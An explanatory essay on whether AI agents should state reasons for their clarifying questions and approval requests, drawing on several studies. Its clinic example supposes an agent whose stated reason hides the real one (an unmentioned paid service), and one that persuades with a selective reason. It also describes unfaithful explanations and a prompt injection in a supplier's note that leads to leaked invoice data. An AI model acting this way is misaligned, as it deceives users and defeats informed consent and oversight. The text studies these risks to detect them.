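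Giving a reason for a query is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the drawbacks, mainly the time spent reading it. Suppose a question takes 10 seconds to answer and people get 20% of answers wrong, so that each answer provides 0.28 bits. Adding a reason that takes 5 seconds to read lowers the error rate to 15% and raises the information per answer to 0.39 bits. But the learner then gets slightly less information per second of the person's time (0.026 bits instead of 0.028). If the learner has plenty of other questions, it should leave out the reason and ask more of them, unless the reason would bring the error rate below 14%.

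The result changes if one reason covers many questions. A person who reads once that her labels will train a car to brake for cyclists can keep that reason in mind for the next 20 photographs. Reading it then adds only a quarter of a second per photograph, and she provides about 0.038 bits per second. An agent can explain a general purpose or a lasting uncertainty once for many questions, but the bar charts in the income study did not allow this because every profile came with a new one.

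## When the stated reason is wrong or is not the real one

A wrong reason takes as long to read as a right one, and it can get the agent a worse answer than giving no reason would.

Suppose the owner of a dental clinic asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, to build a booking system. The agent asks her to choose between two designs. Design A stores the bookings on a computer in the clinic, so patients' data never leaves the building. Design B stores them with a cloud company, so she can open the system from home. She has told the agent that privacy matters to her, but she hasn't mentioned that she plans the week's bookings at home every Sunday.

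The agent gives a reason with its question, and the reason can fail in three ways:

- The agent may misdiagnose what it needs to know. It says it is unsure how much privacy matters to her, which she has already told it, and overlooks whether she works from home.
- The stated reason may not be what led to the question. The agent says it wants to know whether she works from home, but it is asking because its instructions require a user's consent before it buys a paid service, and design B costs $40 a month.
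- The agent may give a reason because it persuades. It has already written most of design B, and it says that a broken computer could wipe out a clinic's bookings.

### Asking about the wrong thing

If the agent says it is unsure about privacy, the owner will probably compare the designs on privacy and choose A. Suppose working from home matters twice as much to her as privacy (weights of 2 and 1), and the designs differ by one unit on each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose A 27% of the time if she weighed both, but 73% if she considered only privacy. If she did choose A, the agent would learn only what she had already told it and would build a system she can't use on Sundays.

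A learner can also lose what it had learned before it asked. When the robot in Merker and colleagues' study of choices mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards its estimate. How people would respond to such a mistake is unknown, because the robot always named the right feature to them.

The feature the robot overlooks may be the bigger problem. Suppose its explanation names the laptop, but the earlier teaching had neglected the distance from people. The robot then keeps its misleading estimate for people and treats it as reliable. It assumes that anyone who heard the explanation ignored everything except the laptop, so it learns nothing about people, however many answers it collects. It would have done better to ask without an explanation, because it could then have learned about both features from each choice.

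The weighting in Merker and colleagues' demonstration study would cause the same trouble. In learning how far to keep the mug from people, the robot would rely on the early demonstrations, which were careless about that distance, and discount the new ones, even if someone had taken care over it this time. Neither study's robot revises its diagnosis based on the answers, although the researchers suggest this as a next step for choices.

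### Can people guess what a model is unsure about?

Misdiagnosis would do less harm if people could work out for themselves what the agent was missing. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, give some reason to doubt that they can. They used conversations in which one player described a clip-art scene and another asked questions while trying to recreate it. They had a small neural network follow the same instructions and measured how unsure it was about which pictures to add and about their size, orientation and position. They then tested whether its uncertainty predicted when the human players had asked a question.

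The predictions were only slightly better than random guessing. Their average precision was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. This was partly because people were inconsistent. Among 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture but not its size, only about 6% led to a question about size. When the position was missing, about 24% of 240 instructions led to a question about it. However, players who didn't ask weren't necessarily sure, since they may have guessed or expected to hear more later.

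The network's uncertainty was still a good guide to when an answer would help. Asking about size whenever it was unsure raised the share of pictures it drew at the right size from 76.9% to 87.3%. Asking at the moments human players had chosen raised the share only to 77.3%. Asking the same number of questions at random moments also did worse than asking when unsure. A program filled in every answer from the correct scene, so nobody had to understand the questions.

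These results suggest that a model may need information that a person would not think to mention. If so, an accurate reason would be useful, because the person could not guess it. But the network is much simpler than a current language model, so the mismatch may be smaller or larger for today's agents.

### A fluent reason for any question

MYCIN answered WHY from a record of the goals it was pursuing, so it could cite only goals that had contributed to the question. A language model can write a plausible reason for any question, whether or not that reason contributed to its asking.

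In the clinic, the agent says it wants to know whether the owner works from home. She says yes and picks B without learning that it costs $40 a month, so the agent doesn't have the informed consent its instructions required. An experimenter who checked only whether her answer about working from home was accurate would find nothing wrong.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, describe an agent called ARIA that shows experts much more of its reasoning. It screens customers of the payment service TikTok Pay by deciding whether a new customer is the same person as someone on a watchlist. For each case, it works as follows:

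1. It makes a preliminary judgement.
2. It asks itself a fixed set of questions, such as what evidence it used, what it assumed, and whether it knows the relevant rules.
3. It uses its own answers to rate its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If its confidence isn't high and it has queries left, it sends an expert a query together with this self-questioning.
5. It stores the expert's reply and marks any older rules that the reply replaces.

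In one of the researchers' examples, a customer and a person on the watchlist have the same date of birth and names that differ only by a space, but the watchlist doesn't list a nationality. The agent judges that they match but notes that it has no rule for a missing nationality. An expert who reads this can supply both a verdict and a rule that the agent can apply to later cases. But she also sees the agent's preliminary judgement and may anchor on it.

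He and colleagues did not compare experts who saw the agent's self-questioning with experts who did not. The closest comparison they made was between the full agent and a version without self-questioning. With 100 queries, the full agent caught 83.3% of the 156 true matches and the reduced one caught 81.4%, a difference of only three people. The reduced agent had also lost its means of judging when and what to ask, so even a larger difference would not have shown that the experts gave better answers.

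ARIA's self-questioning comes before the query and feeds into it, so it is more likely to contain the real reason for asking than an explanation written afterwards. It may still leave that reason out, because something the model never mentions may have influenced its confidence.

Models' explanations of their answers can leave out what influenced them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that used a hint in the prompt usually left it out of their stated reasoning. Both studies tested older models on set questions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an agent's stated reason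 for asking something is the real one.

A developer could test an agent's stated reason more directly by removing the uncertainty it cites. If the owner says at the start that she works from home on Sundays, an agent that asked because it was unsure about this should stop asking. If it asks just as often and now gives another reason, the first one probably made little difference. A question can have several causes, so the developer should also remove the instruction about paid services and see whether the agent stops asking. Each version needs many runs, because a model may behave differently from one run to the next.

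### Scoring questions without people

Researchers often score a clarifying question by how much the reply helps with the final task. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, do this with trivia. One of their questions is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. They tell a model that Terry Riley is the composer but delete the sentence with his date of birth. The model asks one question. A second model picks a reply from about 40 sentences, and a third uses it to answer the trivia question. The researchers then calculate

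recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with all the facts − score without it)

If the third model scores 40 without the missing sentence, 50 with the reply and 80 with all the facts, recovery is 25%.

Questions from GPT-4o, now an old model, recovered 41.7%, while a dummy program that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%. Toles and colleagues suspect that the answering model tends to pick sentences that share words with the question. If so, adding a reason could raise the score just by adding the right words. Such a test cannot show whether a reason would help a person, who might find it confusing or too long to read.

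He and colleagues used real experts for the payment cases, but in a second test, on legal contracts, they used a language model as the expert. Simulated answerers let researchers test thousands of questions cheaply, and they are adequate for checking whether a question asks for the right fact. They are less suitable for studying reasons, because the main effects of reasons depend on people's attention, effort and trust.

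### Approval requests

Many agents also ask for permission before acting, for instance before deleting a file or sending an email. A limited search of recent preprints found no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that varied only whether a language-model agent gave a reason for its approval request or clarifying question. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

Some related experiments vary something other than the agent's stated reason for asking. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that asked clarifying questions with assistants that did not. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), people shopping for a sweater could ask what a feature meant, which helps them understand the question but does not tell them why the agent is asking.

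*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest study of approval. In its example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request appears harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

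The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four versions of the approval screen. Everyone judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
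| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced these approvals further. The adjusted reduction relative to the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The screens did not differ in whether the agent said why it wanted to act.

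A reason from the agent might not have helped in the invoice example. "The auditor needs this report" is true, but it doesn't mention the raw data in the report or the hidden instructions that put it there. Hossain and colleagues therefore took the facts shown on the screen from a separate monitor that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's account. But in a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and people would not have seen a warning about the rest.

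Commands can hide their effects in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval by showing a command instead of what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. If the agent explains, "I need to install the project," the user learns the purpose but not whether the script deletes anything.

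### Reasons that persuade

A broken computer could wipe out the clinic's bookings, as the agent says. But the agent doesn't mention that automatic backups would solve the problem, or that it has already written most of design B, so the owner could check everything it says and still be misled.

An agent can mislead users without intending to. If its developers train it on how often users approve its proposals, they will reinforce whatever wording wins approval, including wording that makes a proposal sound safer than it is.

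The damage can be large even when approval rises. Suppose design A suits half of all clinics and design B the other half. After a neutral question, owners pick the design that suits them 85% of the time. The warning about broken computers pushes owners towards B, so that 95% of the owners B suits choose it, but so do 75% of the owners A suits. Approval of B rises from 50% to 85%, and a developer who tracked only approval would think the agent had improved. But the share of owners who get the right design falls from 85% to 60%, and the information in each answer falls from 0.39 bits to 0.06.

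Clarifying questions can make people less careful even when they come without a misleading reason. In an experiment with 180 participants, Zheng and colleagues found that people felt better understood when the assistant asked clarifying questions, but spent less time reviewing its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A considerate-sounding reason might strengthen this effect, but the researchers did not test that.

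### Why agents should still give reasons

People can challenge a reason only if the agent states it. If the clinic's agent says it is unsure about privacy, the owner can correct its mistake in one sentence: "I've already told you about that, but I need to use the system at home on Sundays." If the agent had only asked her to choose A or B, she might not have noticed the same mistake.

She needs to be able to reply freely, and the agent has to act on what she says. Two buttons marked A and B would not let her correct the agent. Merker and colleagues' robot would have the same problem, because people can answer only by choosing a path. If they could also tell the robot that it had named the wrong feature, it could restore the estimate it had discarded and ask about something else.

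Letting users reject an agent's reason separately from its proposal would also help. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user can more easily make clear which she means when the agent has given a reason for its request.

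The owner is best able to challenge the agent's reason when the agent has misjudged her needs, because she knows them better than it does. She is less able to tell when a plausible reason is not the real one, because she cannot see what led the agent to ask. To check that, she needs evidence from outside the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues' screen lets people open the recorded events behind each claim. The clinic's agent could similarly link its question to the instruction about paid services, and the software that runs the agent could confirm that this instruction triggered the question.

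Giving reasons may discourage people from challenging them, which would make the reasons less useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when a model's answer came with an explanation or sources. Some may have had no doubts left, while others may have been convinced without checking the answer. The experiment tested a model's answers rather than its questions, but it suggests that designers should explicitly invite corrections instead of assuming that people will offer them.

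Developers can also test a stated reason when users don't question it. They can rerun the clinic's request twice, once with the owner saying that she works from home and once with her saying that she never does. If the agent builds the same design both times, it probably did not need her answer, despite its stated reason.
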